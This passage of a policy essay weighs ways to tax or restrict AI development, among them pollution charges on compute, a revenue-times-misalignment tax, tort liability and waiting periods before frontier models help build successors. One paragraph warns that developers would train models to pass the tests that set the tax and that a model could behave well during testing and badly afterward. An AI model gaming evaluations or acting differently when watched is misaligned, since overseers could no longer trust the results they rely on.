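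No government knows the expected harm from an AI catastrophe. Estimates of pollution damage run from about $40 to $190 per MWh, a wide range but one a legislature could work with. If AI development brings a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a $100 trillion loss, the expected harm is $10 billion a year, close to the damage from AI's pollution. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected harm is $1 trillion a year. Reasonable people hold both views, so a tax on catastrophic risk would depend almost entirely on whose guess the government used.

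A price also works poorly for harm that can't be undone. Faivre and Cen suggest charging close to the customer when harm grows with use, as pollution does. When harm comes from an irreversible step, such as making a frontier model freely available without safeguards, they suggest charging early in the supply chain. By Weitzman's rule, a limit would be safer than a price if the danger rises steeply past some point.

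Faivre and Cen also mention tax credits for firms that meet safety benchmarks. Such a credit would reward safety, but if it were taken off a pollution charge, a firm that met the benchmarks and ran on coal could pay less than a firm that ran on gas and did not meet them. A separate payment for meeting the benchmarks would avoid this problem.

### Taxing AI to slow it down

Some supporters of a compute tax want it because it would reduce AI use across the board, though their main concern is jobs. The Nobel laureate economist Simon Johnson called it "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation" (quoted in Cato Institute, 2026). Representative Greg Casar similarly argued for a broader AI tax in The American Prospect, describing slower adoption by large companies as "a feature as much as a bug." He would adjust the rate until AI created jobs as fast as it eliminated them.

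A pollution charge would be too small to affect many hiring decisions. It would add about 1.5 cents to the cost of an AI agent's task that saves an hour of labor costing $40. Johnson's tax would have to be hundreds of times larger than the pollution charge to affect many of those decisions.

At those rates, the objection in Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* is serious. The libertarian think tank argues that a compute tax differs from a cigarette tax because every pack of cigarettes does harm, while AI also helps doctors and engineers. It concludes that an across-the-board cut in computing would lose more than it gained, but it estimates neither the gains nor the losses, so its confidence is hard to justify. Its stronger point is that a tax on computing hits both AI that replaces workers and AI that makes them more productive.

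Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford suggested a more direct remedy to the Wall Street Journal, PYMNTS reported, which is to end the tax advantage of replacing workers with machines. Companies that do so pay less in total taxes, partly because they no longer owe payroll taxes on those workers. Ending that advantage would change the choice between a worker and a machine without making weather forecasts more expensive.

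### Instruments aimed at danger

A tax could instead depend on how safe a model is. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) proposes one equal to

*T* = *R* × *M*

where *R* is the revenue from an AI system and *M* measures its misalignment, from 0 for a perfectly aligned system to 1 for a completely misaligned one. A company earning $10 billion with a system scored at 0.2 would pay $2 billion, and would save $1 billion by bringing the score down to 0.1. That is a far better incentive than a charge on electricity could provide, provided someone can measure *M*.

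No test can reliably measure a model's risk. Developers would train their models to pass any test used to set the tax, and a model could behave well during the test and badly afterward. The formula also gives a tax of zero for any model that earns no revenue, including one a company uses only for its own research. The same paper considers requiring a license to release artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of what people can. It warns that large companies might shape the licensing rules in their favor, since startups would have to meet the same requirements.

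Legal liability avoids the need to predict the harm, since a court sets damages after something goes wrong. It works less well for the largest disasters, because a company can lose no more than it is worth. If a company worth $100 billion takes a 1 percent risk of doing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 billion but the company's own expected loss is $1 billion, so it has reason to spend only a hundredth of what it should on precautions. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could have been catastrophic, courts add punitive damages for the larger risk the company ran. This relies on a close call happening before the disaster and on a jury recognizing it.

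Governments could also restrict where firms use AI. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modeled a technology that raises productivity but may turn out to be harmful in ways people discover only gradually. In their model, it is best to adopt such a technology slowly at first and faster as evidence of safety accumulates. When the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly. A rule that treats every sector alike helps but is generally not enough. An electricity charge is such a rule, since a translation service would pay the same rate as software that controls a power grid.

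The proposals that most directly address the use of AI to build better AI would limit how companies use their newest models. Amodei has suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that the longer wait, if it started in January 2027 and covered every improvement, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months.

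Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed it by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the same family of models, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm either one, and neither can yet be checked against real events.

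Lifland would prefer to cap the computing that companies devote to AI research, which the 8.4 percent charge barely affects. Scher and colleagues would likewise halt dangerous research while letting people keep today's safe applications. If either limit worked, companies would probably use the spare chips to sell more computing to customers. Data centers might then use as much electricity as before, so the government would still need a separate charge for the pollution.
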